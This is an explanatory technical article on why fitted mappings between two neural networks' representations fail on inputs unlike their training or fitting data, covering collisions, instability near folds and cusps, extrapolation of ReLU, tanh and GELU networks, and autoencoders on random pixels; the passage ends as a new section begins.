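# How learned mappings between neural network representations break down away from the training data

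## What a mapping between two networks is

A mapping between two neural networks is a function that takes one network's internal activity on an input and returns the other network's internal activity on the same input or a matching one. Researchers fit these functions because two networks that do the same job usually represent what they have learned differently, so activity values copied directly from one into the other are meaningless there. A good mapping translates between the two representations, but it is most reliable on the kind of input used to fit it and can be badly wrong on other kinds.

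### Layers, activations and coordinates

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the chain as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Layer $f^{(1)}$ takes the input, each later layer takes the result of the one before it, and layer $f^{(L)}$ produces the output. A layer consists of neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, for a given input. Usually the neuron adds up the activations of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed curve such as tanh. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples.

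A network's *representation* of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input at a chosen layer or set of neurons. For a layer of 500 neurons, the list is 500 numbers, or a point in a space with 500 axes, one per neuron. Those axes are the network's internal coordinates, and the task the network is trained on does very little to determine them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, and the output neuron multiplies them by 2 and 5 and adds the results, which gives 11. Another network could have the same neurons in the opposite order, with activations 1 and 3 and weights 5 and 2. Its first neuron could instead be ten times as active, with activations 30 and 1 and weights 0.2 and 5. It could also replace the first activation with the sum of the two, giving activations 4 and 1, with weights 2 and 3. Every version outputs 11, and their outputs would still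 match for any other values of the original activations.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general case for a two-layer linear network, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$ and whose hidden representation is $h = W_1 x$. If $Q$ is any invertible matrix, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ leaves the output the same but changes the hidden representation from $h$ to $Qh$. The paper illustrates this freedom with weights that arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, in a network that still solves its task as well as any such network can. Extra constraints reduce the freedom. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, for instance, the hidden representation can only be rotated or reflected. Networks with nonlinear neurons have fewer exact symmetries of this simple kind, though reordering the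 neurons is always one of them.

The training procedure partly determines which of many equivalent weight settings a network ends up with. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Plato to Aristotle* for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. The final setting also depends on the random starting weights and any other random draws during training, all governed by a number called the seed. *Transformations between deep neural networks* (Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis, 2020) starts from the observation that training one architecture twice on the same data, with the same loss and algorithm, can produce two different networks whose outputs on the training data are practically the same.

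*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks that differed in their earlier training history and then went through 10,000 further updates under the same conditions. Average accuracy ended at 98.6% for one member of each pair and 98.5% for the other. But the two members still gave different answers on 2.7% of examples, and the measured difference between their representations stayed clearly above zero.

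Much of the difference between separately trained networks is superficial. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* shows that a single affine layer (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) can match the inner representations of image networks with surprisingly high accuracy when the networks share an architecture but start from different random weights.

### The networks' data and the mapping's data

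The *training distribution* is the range of inputs a network trained on and how often each kind appeared. Inputs unlike these are *out of distribution*. The boundary is usually vague, but it can be exact in a toy problem. Bertalan and colleagues trained two small networks to compute $-x^2$ using only values of $x$ between $-1$ and $0$. Both networks follow the parabola closely on that interval, but their outputs diverge from each other between $0$ and $1$.

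Real networks do this too. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) describes the standard observation that repeating a training run with only the seed changed can produce a model with identical test performance but significantly different behaviour on other data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) attributes the difference to which algorithm training happened to find. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that two networks agree far from their training data, and a mapping between them has to account for how each network behaves there.

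The mapping also has its own data, called the *fitting set*. A researcher runs both networks on this collection of inputs, records both representations of each input, and adjusts the mapping until it turns one into the other. The fitting set can be wider than the training data. In the parabola example, the networks trained on $[-1,0]$, and Bertalan and colleagues built a mapping between the networks' hidden neurons from activations over all of $[-1,1]$. For language models, the fitting set is usually far narrower than the training data, because the models train on enormous bodies of text and a mapping between two of them may use only a few thousand sentences.

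A mapping fitted on a narrow set of data can work well for concepts that appear in that data and poorly for others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a mapping between two language models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-3B, fitted on 5,000 movie reviews and used to transfer *probes*, small classifiers that detect a concept from a network's activations. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the transfer, a probe for sentiment scored 0.966, but a probe for toxic language scored 0.596 and one for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) scored 0.523. Both models were almost certainly familiar with toxic text. The paper's explanation is that movie reviews do not trigger the activation patterns on which toxicity depends, so the mapping could not be fitted to those patterns.

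Narrow fitting sets work better in other results. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports on affine maps between the output spaces of five text-embedding models, fitted on general text from Wikipedia and IMDB that was unrelated to the test task. These maps transferred largely but not fully to four classification datasets, and 64 or 128 examples from the task itself closed most of the remaining gap. How much the choice of fitting set matters evidently varies with the models and with what information the mapping has to preserve, so researchers have to measure it case by case. A mapping may fail on a new input only because the input is unlike the fitting data, so the failure does not show that the input was unlike the networks' training data. In such cases, more varied fitting data could fix the problem entirely.

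### Three versions of the problem

Bertalan and colleagues pose the problem in three forms. The networks are $N_1$ and $N_2$, and $D$ is a finite collection of inputs. The inputs may have many components, but they vary in only $d$ independent ways, where $d$ is their *intrinsic dimension*. For example, pictures of an object turning on a stand contain thousands of pixels but have $d = 1$, because the angle determines the whole picture.

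*Outputs to outputs.* Find an invertible map $T_A$ such that, for every $x$ in $D$,

$$T_A(N_1(x)) = N_2(x).$$

This version needs the least access, since anyone who can run both networks can attempt it. When both have learned the same task well, $T_A$ is close to the identity, so it is interesting only where their outputs differ. Outputs also give limited evidence about a network's internal computation, because a network that returns one number has discarded most of what it computed.

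*Internal neurons to internal neurons.* Select $\ell$ neurons inside each network, write $N_1^{\text{sel}}(x)$ and $N_2^{\text{sel}}(x)$ for their activations, and find an invertible map $T_B$ such that, for every $x$ in $D$,

$$T_B(N_1^{\text{sel}}(x)) = N_2^{\text{sel}}(x), \qquad \ell \ge 2d+1.$$

The condition on $\ell$ comes from a theorem that Hassler Whitney proved in 1936. Roughly, $2d+1$ smooth measurements in general position are enough to distinguish all points of a $d$-dimensional set. For the turning object, $d=1$, so three neurons are enough. Fewer may be enough in some cases, but the guarantee fails if an earlier layer is too narrow to keep the inputs distinct.

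*Different but matching inputs.* Two cameras film the same turning object from different angles, and each network receives the pictures from one camera. No input is common to both, yet every picture from one camera has a partner from the other. Let $R$ be the rule that takes each input of $N_1$ to its partner. The requirement becomes

$$T_B(N_1^{\text{sel}}(x)) = N_2^{\text{sel}}(R(x)).$$

Here Bertalan and colleagues assume that $R$ is an isometry, meaning that the distance between any two inputs on one side equals the distance between their partners on the other. This is the relevant version when two laboratories observe the same phenomenon through different instruments.

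All three equations have to hold only for $x$ in $D$, which is a weak requirement when $D$ is finite. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ each give every input in $D$ a distinct representation, a lookup table satisfies it. The requirement becomes strong only when we also want the map to be smooth and to keep working between and beyond the points of $D$. Bertalan and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about how the networks behave outside $D$, because they want to test that behavior.

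### From A to B, and from B to A

Their definitions require an invertible map, so network A's representation must determine network B's, and B's must determine A's. One of these may hold without the other. *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018) treats them separately. A representation $\phi$ *covers* a representation $\phi'$ if some map $E$ gives $\phi'(x) \approx E\phi(x)$ for every input $x$, so that $\phi$ contains at least as much information as $\phi'$. Two representations are *equivalent* only if each covers the other.

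One-way cases are easy to find. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analyse, a hidden layer may carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided the next layer cancels them, or it may drop them. Both kinds of network compute the same outputs on the training data. A mapping from the first kind to the second only has to discard the extra information, whereas the reverse mapping would have to produce information that its input lacks. The parabola networks are another case, because over the whole of $[-1,1]$ no function maps the output of $N_2$ back to the output of $N_1$.

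Mappings fitted in both directions between two networks are generally not inverses of each other. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use neutral text to fit affine maps between three language models, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, and fit each direction separately. Least-squares fits in the two directions undo each other only if the fit is perfect, and no inverse exists if the two representations have different numbers of dimensions.

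The direction of the mapping depends on what is being transferred, and it is easy to get backwards. Using model A's probe on model B requires the mapping from B to A. The probe computes the score $w^\top h_A$ from A's representation $h_A$, so B's representation $h_B$ must first be mapped into A's coordinates. The score then becomes $w^\top M_{B\to A}\,h_B$, where $M_{B\to A}$ is the matrix of the mapping from B to A (the constant term is omitted because it shifts all scores equally). *Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Using A's steering vector on B requires the mapping from A to B.

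### What people want mappings for

Bertalan and colleagues first used such mappings to test whether two models have learned the same thing. Two models belong to the same equivalence class if a smooth, invertible mapping links their activations, however different their weights look. *Model Alignment Search* describes a more demanding test of whether the translated information plays the same role in the other network. The method learns invertible linear maps that align part of one network's representation with part of another's. It can then transfer a value, such as the running count in a counting task, between networks trained from different seeds.

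A second use is calibration. Two groups may have different models of the same physical process, or one group's model may have the right shape but the wrong numbers. A mapping from one of these models to a better one, or to experimental measurements, corrects it without retraining it from scratch.

Mappings can also help researchers reuse parts of one network with another. Building a probe takes labelled examples, and a mapping can avoid the need to build a new probe for every model. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred in the way just described kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Lenc and Vedaldi reused larger components, joining the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. They called the results "Franken-CNNs". The parts do not fit together without an adapter because, as *The Geometry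 of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, independent training produces incompatible coordinate systems.

When a mapping breaks down, the failure is a finding for someone testing whether two networks have learned the same thing. But anyone relying on a borrowed probe could be misled without noticing, because an affine formula returns a number for every input, whether or not a translation exists.

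### Where the question of breakdown came from

The idea of studying the breakdown for its own sake came out of chemical engineering, where researchers fit networks to data from physical processes. Ioannis Kevrekidis gave a talk on it at the 2019 annual meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The talk's abstract, *When Have Two Networks Learned the Same Task?* (Kevrekidis, Bertalan and colleagues, 2019), proposed dividing the input space into regions where the representations of two networks translate into each other and regions where they do not. Where they do not, the mapping has *singularities*, points where it ceases to exist as a smooth function or its derivative grows without bound. The abstract argued that finding these points is a useful way to compare how different networks generalise. It also reported that when the outputs of two networks cannot be mapped onto each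 other, the activations of the inner layers give "a richer picture".

The 2020 paper gave the definitions above, an algorithm and a few small demonstrations, but left the breakdown mostly unexplored. In its closing paragraphs, Bertalan and colleagues note that a calibration between two models may hold over a large part of the input space and still fail far from the training set. They propose to study that failure by moving away from the training data and locating the singularities along the way. They called the systematic study of these points, and of what they imply about the underlying physics, "an important frontier for data-driven modeling research". In July 2024, the journal *Chaos* published a peer-reviewed article by the same three researchers, *Transformations establishing equivalence across neural networks*. Its subtitle is the question from the title of the 2019 talk.

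## Why a mapping stops working

A mapping from network A to network B can go wrong on a new input for three reasons. In a *collision*, A represents two inputs identically but B represents them differently, so no function of A's representation can be right on both. In an *instability*, a correct mapping exists, but its derivative is so large that a small error in A's activations becomes a large error in the output. In a *wrong extrapolation*, a correct and stable mapping exists, but the mapping fitted on other inputs doesn't match it on the new one.

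More varied fitting data or a better formula can fix a wrong extrapolation but not a collision. Fixing a collision requires reading more neurons from A, including at least one that responds differently to the two inputs. More precise activations reduce the damage from an instability but don't remove the instability.

Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, give an exact criterion for collisions. Write $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ for the two networks' representations of an input $x$, and let $S$ be a closed and bounded region of inputs. Among all pairs of inputs in $S$ that A represents identically, find the pair that B represents most differently:

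$$p^\star = \max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in S} \|f_B(x_1) - f_B(x_2)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_A(x_1) = f_A(x_2).$$

B's representation is a function of A's on $S$ exactly when $p^\star = 0$. Enlarging $S$ can create collisions but cannot remove them, so whether a mapping exists depends on $S$. If both representations are continuous and $p^\star = 0$, the mapping is also continuous. Its derivative can still be arbitrarily large, so instability is a separate problem.

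### An example with one input

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows all three failures. Networks A and B both train on inputs $x$ between $-1$ and $0$, and each has one feature (a quantity computed from its activations). Network A's feature is $x$ itself, and network B's is $v = -(x-0.25)^2$. The example resembles the parabola experiment but is simpler. In that experiment, one network's output reversed direction outside the training interval and the other's did not.

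Going from A to B is easy, because the formula for $v$ applies to every $x$. Going from B to A means solving that formula for $x$. On the training interval the solution is

$$x = 0.25 - \sqrt{-v}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dv} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{-v}} = \frac{1}{0.5 - 2x} \quad (x < 0.25).$$

Suppose a researcher has found this formula exactly and now applies it to inputs further and further to the right.

| Input $x$ | B's feature $v$ | Derivative of the mapping at $v$ | Value returned | Error |
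|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-1.5625$ | 0.4 | $-1$ | 0 |
| 0 | $-0.0625$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | $-0.0025$ | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.24 | $-0.0001$ | 50 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | infinite | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $-0.0625$ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $-0.5625$ | 0.67 | $-0.5$ | 1.5 |

Up to $x = 0.25$ the mapping is correct but increasingly unstable. At $x = 0.24$, misreading B's feature $v$ as $0$ instead of $-0.0001$ moves the answer from 0.24 to 0.25, an error 100 times larger than the misreading. If the reading is slightly above zero, the formula takes the square root of a negative number and gives no real answer. Although the derivative is infinite at $v = 0$, the error stays finite when the formula does give an answer. Misreading $v$ by $\varepsilon$ shifts the answer by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

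B's feature $v$ increases until $x = 0.25$ and then decreases, and this turning point is called a *fold*. Every input above the fold gives the same $v$ as one below it. For example, $x = 0.5$ gives the same $v$ as $x = 0$, and $x = 1$ gives the same $v$ as $x = -0.5$. For any $x$ above the fold, the formula returns the matching input below it, $0.5 - x$, so the error grows by 2 for every unit increase in $x$.

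The derivative is a useful warning only as inputs approach the fold, because beyond it the derivative returns to ordinary values. Checking whether B's activations look unfamiliar works even worse. During training, $v$ ranged from $-1.5625$ to $-0.0625$. Inputs between 0 and 0.5 push $v$ outside that range, but the mapping is still right for half of those inputs. From $x = 0.5$ to $x = 1.5$, every value of $v$ is one that B also produces on training inputs, so the check passes even though the translation is wrong.

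A mapping fitted only on inputs from 0.5 to 1 would work, because $x = 0.25 + \sqrt{-v}$ there. But no single mapping can cover both those inputs and the training interval.

Now suppose B has a second feature, $w = x^2$. It has a fold of its own, at $x = 0$. But the two features fold in different places, so the pair $(v, w)$ never repeats. Adding them gives $v + w = 0.5x - 0.0625$, and therefore

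$$x = 2(v + w) + 0.125.$$

This mapping is exact for every $x$ and only doubles an error in either feature, so the collision came from reading too few of B's neurons.

There is now a mapping that is correct for every input, but fitting on the training interval is not guaranteed to produce it. On inputs from $-1$ to $0$, the formulas $0.25 - \sqrt{-v}$, $-\sqrt{w}$ and $2(v+w) + 0.125$ all return exactly $x$, so they fit the training data equally well. At $x = 1$ they return $-0.5$, $-1$ and $1$, so only the third is still correct.

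The mapping from A to B can fail in the same way, even though there was never a collision in that direction. The best straight-line fit to B's feature on the training interval is about $v = 1.5x + 0.104$. With evenly spread inputs, it accounts for 97% of the variance in $v$ and is never off by more than 0.17. At $x = 1$, outside that interval, the line gives 1.60, but B's feature is $-0.56$. Fitting a quadratic to the same data would have given the right formula.

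### From one input direction to many

For representations with many neurons, the *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives, replaces the slope. $J_A(x)$ and $J_B(x)$ are the Jacobians of representations A and B at input $x$, with respect to the $d$ independent ways the inputs vary. The *rank* of $J_A$ is the number of independent input directions that change A's representation. The remaining directions form its *null space*, and a small step along any of them leaves A's activations unchanged to first order.

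If the turning object from the previous section is lit by a lamp with a dimmer, then $d = 2$. Suppose A responds only to the angle and B to both the angle and the brightness. $J_A$ then has rank 1 everywhere, and its null space is the brightness direction. B changes along that direction, so there is no mapping from A to B, even for a tiny range of inputs. The reverse mapping exists and discards the brightness.

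The general condition is this. If $J_A$ has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood of an input, and if at every point of that neighbourhood each direction in the null space of $J_A$ also lies in the null space of $J_B$, then close to that input B's representation is a smooth function of A's. The argument has three steps:

1. By a standard result of calculus, the constant-rank theorem, the nearby inputs that share one value of A's representation form a smooth surface of dimension $d$ minus the rank.
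2. Travelling along this surface always means moving in a direction from the null space of $J_A$.
3. B does not respond to those directions either, so B's representation is constant on the surface, and each value of A's representation goes with a single value of B's.

Call the resulting mapping $T$, so that $T(f_A(x)) = f_B(x)$. Differentiating both sides gives $DT \cdot J_A = J_B$, where $DT$ is the derivative of $T$. On the changes that A's activations can actually undergo, the solution is

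$$DT = J_B\, J_A^{+}.$$

Here $J_A^{+}$ is the *pseudoinverse*, which gives the smallest input change that would produce a given small change in A's activations. Other input changes would produce it too, but they differ from the smallest one only in directions that B does not respond to, so they all change B in the same way.

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. The mapping's stretch is at most the largest singular value of $J_B$ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of $J_A$. Instability therefore appears when A's response to some direction fades and B's does not. In the invented example, with B as the source, this is the factor $1/(0.5-2x)$ again. If both responses fade together, the ratio can stay moderate. When A has the feature $x^2$ and B has $3x^2$, both fold at zero, but multiplying by 3 is still a perfect mapping. The condition is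 therefore not necessary for a mapping to exist, though it is sufficient.

Instability can also occur without a collision. Cui and colleagues point out that $x^3$ has zero slope at $x = 0$ but never takes the same value twice. Recovering $x$ from $x^3$ is therefore always possible, but the derivative of this inverse is $1/(3x^2)$, which grows from 33 at $x = 0.1$ to 3,333 at $x = 0.01$.

The formula for $DT$ does not determine the mapping everywhere. If A has 500 neurons but its inputs vary in only two ways, its activations stay on a two-dimensional surface inside a 500-dimensional space. The data determine the mapping only on that surface, so a fitted formula can take any values away from it. An unfamiliar input may well produce activations off the surface.

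### Folds and cusps

The points where a representation loses a direction are called singularities. In 1955, Hassler Whitney studied them for smooth maps from a plane to a plane, which here means inputs that vary in two ways and a representation of two numbers. He showed that an arbitrarily small adjustment can turn any such map into one whose only singularities are folds and cusps, and that further small adjustments move these without removing them. A trained network could have more complicated singularities, but that would require a coincidence among its weights.

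With suitable coordinates $(s,t)$, a fold looks like $(s,t) \mapsto (s^2, t)$. The plane doubles over along the line $s = 0$, as a sheet of paper does along a crease, and the inputs $(0.3, t)$ and $(-0.3, t)$ land on the same point. A *cusp* is an isolated point where two creases meet and disappear:

$$(s,t) \mapsto (s^3 - ts,\; t).$$

When $t$ is negative, the first coordinate always increases with $s$, so no two inputs give the same output. When $t = 1$, the inputs $s = -1$, $0$ and $1$ all give $(0, 1)$. The creases lie where $3s^2 = t$, and the cusp is at the origin. An error of one part in a million in the representation moves the recovered input by up to about a thousandth at an ordinary fold of the form $s^2$, but by up to about a hundredth at the cusp.

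Cui and colleagues found folds in a network that they trained on the Brusselator, a two-variable theoretical model of an oscillating chemical reaction. The network takes the current state and predicts the state a short time later. Its predictions eventually settle on a closed loop. Some states on the loop have one possible predecessor, and others have three, of which only one is physically meaningful. As the state moves around the loop, the two extra predecessors appear together at a single point on a fold, move apart, and later meet on the fold again and vanish. On the part of the loop with three predecessors, the network's prediction alone is not enough to identify the starting state.

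Networks built from ReLU units need a modified definition. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, where the pre-activation $z$ is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Networks of these units are piecewise linear, so their slope jumps instead of passing smoothly through zero. Cui and colleagues therefore look for points where every neighbourhood contains two inputs whose Jacobian determinants have a product of zero or less. This condition covers both changes in the determinant's sign and regions that the network flattens.

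The difference matters in practice because collisions may start at a ReLU fold without any instability beforehand. If B's feature were $|x - 0.25|$ instead of the smooth parabola, the mapping back to $x$ would have a derivative of size 1 right up to the fold.

### Collisions between distant inputs

A mapping's Jacobian describes only how the mapping treats inputs very close to each other. The mapping can send two distant inputs to the same output even if the Jacobian has full column rank at both inputs and everywhere between them.

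Suppose an object turns through an angle $\theta$, and two neurons have activations $\sin\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. As the object makes a full turn, the pair of activations traces a figure of eight. The pair always changes at a nonzero rate, so the Jacobian has rank 1 at every angle and a local mapping to the angle always exists. But the front view ($\theta = 0^\circ$) and the back view ($\theta = 180^\circ$) both give $(0,0)$, so a mapping fitted on angles between $-60^\circ$ and $60^\circ$ would translate the back view as the front view, with an ordinary derivative. A third neuron with activation $\cos\theta$ would separate the two views, since it gives 1 for the front and $-1$ for the back.

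A smooth map between spaces of the same dimension can send different inputs to the same output even if its Jacobian determinant is never zero. For example, the map $(x,y) \mapsto (e^x\cos y,\; e^x \sin y)$ has determinant $e^{2x}$, which is always positive, but its output repeats whenever $y$ increases by $2\pi$. Cui and colleagues incorrectly state that a determinant that is never zero makes such a map invertible everywhere. This does hold for one variable, because a smooth function whose derivative is never zero either always increases or always decreases, so it can't repeat a value. The error does not affect the paper's certified radii, because its main method searches directly for pairs of colliding inputs and does not depend on this claim.

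For larger networks, a researcher can only check a sample of inputs. Ten thousand inputs make about 50 million pairs, and two inputs rarely have exactly equal activations, so in practice the researcher looks for pairs whose activations are very close in A and far apart in B. Such a pair is strong evidence against a usable mapping, but failing to find one is only weak evidence about inputs outside the sample.

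### Networks that keep growing far from the data

Which failure actually occurs depends on what the two networks do with unfamiliar inputs, and that depends largely on their activation functions.

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is affine on each of them. Any ray from the origin eventually enters its last region, and from there on every activation changes at a constant rate with distance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that training makes this happen early. For networks with one hidden layer, in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, they proved that the output along each ray approaches a straight line. The slope of that line depends on the ray's direction, and the discrepancy in slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks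 of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions just outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

Hidden activations in a ReLU network are piecewise linear as well, so the existence of a last region applies to them. Along one ray, at distance $t$, write A's representation as $p_A + t q_A$ and B's as $p_B + t q_B$. If a researcher has fitted the affine mapping $h \mapsto Mh + c$, its error at distance $t$ is

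$$(M p_A + c - p_B) + t\,(M q_A - q_B).$$

The error grows without limit unless $M q_A = q_B$. The slopes $q_A$ and $q_B$ differ between rays, so the same matrix $M$ would have to satisfy this equation in every direction, but the fitting data constrained $M$ only on activations from nearby inputs. The failure is a wrong extrapolation, since a correct mapping exists along any ray where $q_A$ is not zero, because A's representation still determines the distance $t$ there.

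Because B's representation also grows, the error levels off as a fraction of the representation's size. A 10% mismatch in slopes gives a relative error near 10% at any distance. The mapping therefore looks only somewhat worse when measured by relative error, even though its absolute error has become very large.

Xu and colleagues proved that if the target is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, their idealised network learns the target correctly everywhere, given enough data. Two such networks trained on the same target would therefore have matching outputs at any distance. In experiments where the training data covered only some directions, the errors were much larger. An input can also be close to the origin and still be unlike the training data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies such inputs in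 a similar idealised setting and finds that the network extrapolates quadratically rather than linearly.

Most current language models use smoother activation functions, such as GELU. A single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and goes to zero on the other, but a network of them can grow in both directions. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 64 hidden GELU units on $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$. The 34 units with positive input weights made the output grow on the right, with a slope of 5.50, and the 30 with negative input weights made it grow on the left, with a slope of $-5.93$. At $x = 200$ and $x = -200$ the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the correct value is 40,000.

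The two tails are not symmetric, even though the target is. Another training run would probably produce a different pair of slopes. If so, a mapping between the two networks' outputs that is nearly the identity on the training data would drift away from that data at a rate equal to the difference in slopes. The output grew on both sides in 14 of the 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained for this comparison. In the remaining network, every input weight was positive and the left tail flattened out.

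To extrapolate correctly, a ReLU network must be able to represent the target exactly, and its training data must cover every place where the target bends. For example, a ReLU network can represent $|x|$ exactly, and if its training interval contains the corner at zero, it continues the function with essentially no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it does not produce the other forty-seven. When two networks meet both conditions for the same target, their outputs agree everywhere, although their hidden layers may still differ. The evidence comes from very small networks with one input, and few real targets are piecewise linear.

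### Networks that level off

A tanh unit behaves differently because its output stays between $-1$ and $1$. Its slope is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, which is 1 at a pre-activation of $z = 0$ but only about 0.00018 at $z = 5$, so recovering the pre-activation from the activation there multiplies small errors by about 5,500. Far along a ray, most tanh units in the first layer are close to $1$ or $-1$, and moving farther hardly changes the representation.

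If A levels off like this and B does not, a mapping from A to B becomes unstable. Rounding then turns the instability into a collision, where the computer stores the same activation for different inputs even though the mathematical function still distinguishes them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $\tanh(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 above about $z = 9$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, this happens above about $z = 3.5$.

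Rocha and colleagues measured sigmoid networks but not tanh networks. The two are closely related: a tanh unit is a sigmoid unit with rescaled weights and a shifted output, so both kinds of network can represent the same functions. Their sigmoid network, trained on $x^2$ over the same interval, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, both above the target's value of 9 at the edge of the training data. The level on each side depends on the output weights of the units still active there, so two networks can agree closely on the training data and flatten at different levels.

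### Networks that drift toward a constant

The evidence points to a third kind of behaviour in networks whose inputs have thousands of components, such as image classifiers and language models. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar versions, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches in place of photos. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved toward a fixed value, usually close to what they call the *optimal constant solution*, the best single prediction a network can make if it ignores its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data.

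To explain the drift, Kang and colleagues measured activations inside the networks. Training inputs produce activations that line up with the directions the next layer's weights respond to most strongly. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. By the later layers, the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they replaced a late layer's input with zero, the output was close to the optimal constant.

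The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the network, produced larger activations than normal images and moved the predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect in a network that predicts age. The network predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Their main measurements are averages over whole datasets, so individual inputs may behave differently, and they say they do not yet know when the drift is reliable.

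Rocha and colleagues argue that this result and the unlimited growth of ReLU networks are both right in their own settings. They expect outputs to grow in regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (layers that rescale activations to a standard size), and expect a constant where normalisation, a softmax output or high-dimensional inputs limit growth. A softmax turns outputs into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends inside networks without it.

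Part of the answer is probably that the two groups mean different things by "far". Xu and colleagues move the input outward along a ray, so it keeps getting larger. A rotated or noisy image differs from the training images, but its pixel values stay in the normal range. The same ReLU network's output could drift toward a constant as images get noisier and still grow without limit as their pixel values are scaled up.

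The effect on a mapping from A to B depends on both networks:

| A's representation | B's representation | Mapping from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| keeps varying | keeps varying | May exist, but a fitted formula drifts away from it |
| becomes constant | keeps varying | Becomes unstable, then ceases to exist |
| keeps varying | becomes constant | Exists and is trivial, but a fitted affine formula goes on changing |
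| becomes constant | becomes constant | Only has to take one constant to the other |

The last case is the easiest to misread. The optimal constant depends on the loss and the training labels, not the seed, so two classifiers trained on the same data should drift toward the same output. A mapping between their outputs is already close to the identity, and it will appear to work better as inputs move further from the training data, simply because the two outputs are converging. Hidden layers are less predictable because each network has its own biases and therefore its own constant. A mapping fitted on normal inputs may miss B's constant by a fixed amount.

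A mapping's error can be low only because B's representation barely varies, which a researcher can detect by comparing the error with that variation. Suppose a B neuron has a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs and the mapping's typical error is 0.1. On unfamiliar inputs, the standard deviation and the typical error are both 0.05. The error has halved, but the mapping has gone from explaining 99% of the neuron's variance to explaining none of it, so it is no more accurate than always predicting the neuron's average on those inputs.

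### Autoencoders on random pixels

Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, provide early evidence of how differently similar networks can treat inputs far from their training data. They trained autoencoders on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder compresses a 784-pixel image into a bottleneck of a few numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. The architectures differed only in bottleneck size, which ranged from 2 to 19 numbers. The researchers used two seeds, then ran the trained networks on ten datasets, each with 70,000 random-pixel images. The distribution of pixel values varied between datasets, from mostly dark to mostly bright.

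Autoencoders with narrow bottlenecks turned the random pixels into something that looked like a digit, and the digit varied from seed to seed. Those with wider bottlenecks gave nearly the same output for broad groups of random images, with one output for the darker datasets and another for the rest. These outputs looked like written characters but were not any of the ten digits, and they also differed between seeds and bottleneck sizes. Each network's outputs had therefore become almost constant, as Kang and colleagues later found for other networks, but here the networks did not share the same constant.

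A mapping fitted on digits from the outputs of one such autoencoder to those of another would be close to the identity. On random pixels, the first network would output a character that isn't in the input, and the mapping would return nearly the same character, even though the second network had output something different.

The output alone was also not always enough to tell that an input was unfamiliar. When a network rebuilt noise as a convincing digit, its Jacobian at that input was often quite unlike its Jacobian on real digits, and the researchers infer that the bottleneck activations were far from those of any real digit.

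Agarwala and colleagues also checked whether each autoencoder preserves orientation, meaning that it maps a small patch of inputs to its output without mirroring it. The autoencoders almost always preserved orientation on training digits, but those with wide bottlenecks reversed it about half the time on all but the darkest random datasets. A reversal does not prove that the encoder has a fold, because the computed quantity depends on both the encoder and the decoder and can change sign while both still register every direction. The researchers also did not fit mappings between their autoencoders, so their results cannot separate collisions from wrong extrapolations. The results do show that training on digits fixed very little about how these networks treat noise, including whether two of them treat it alike.

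## What similarity scores can and cannot tell you first

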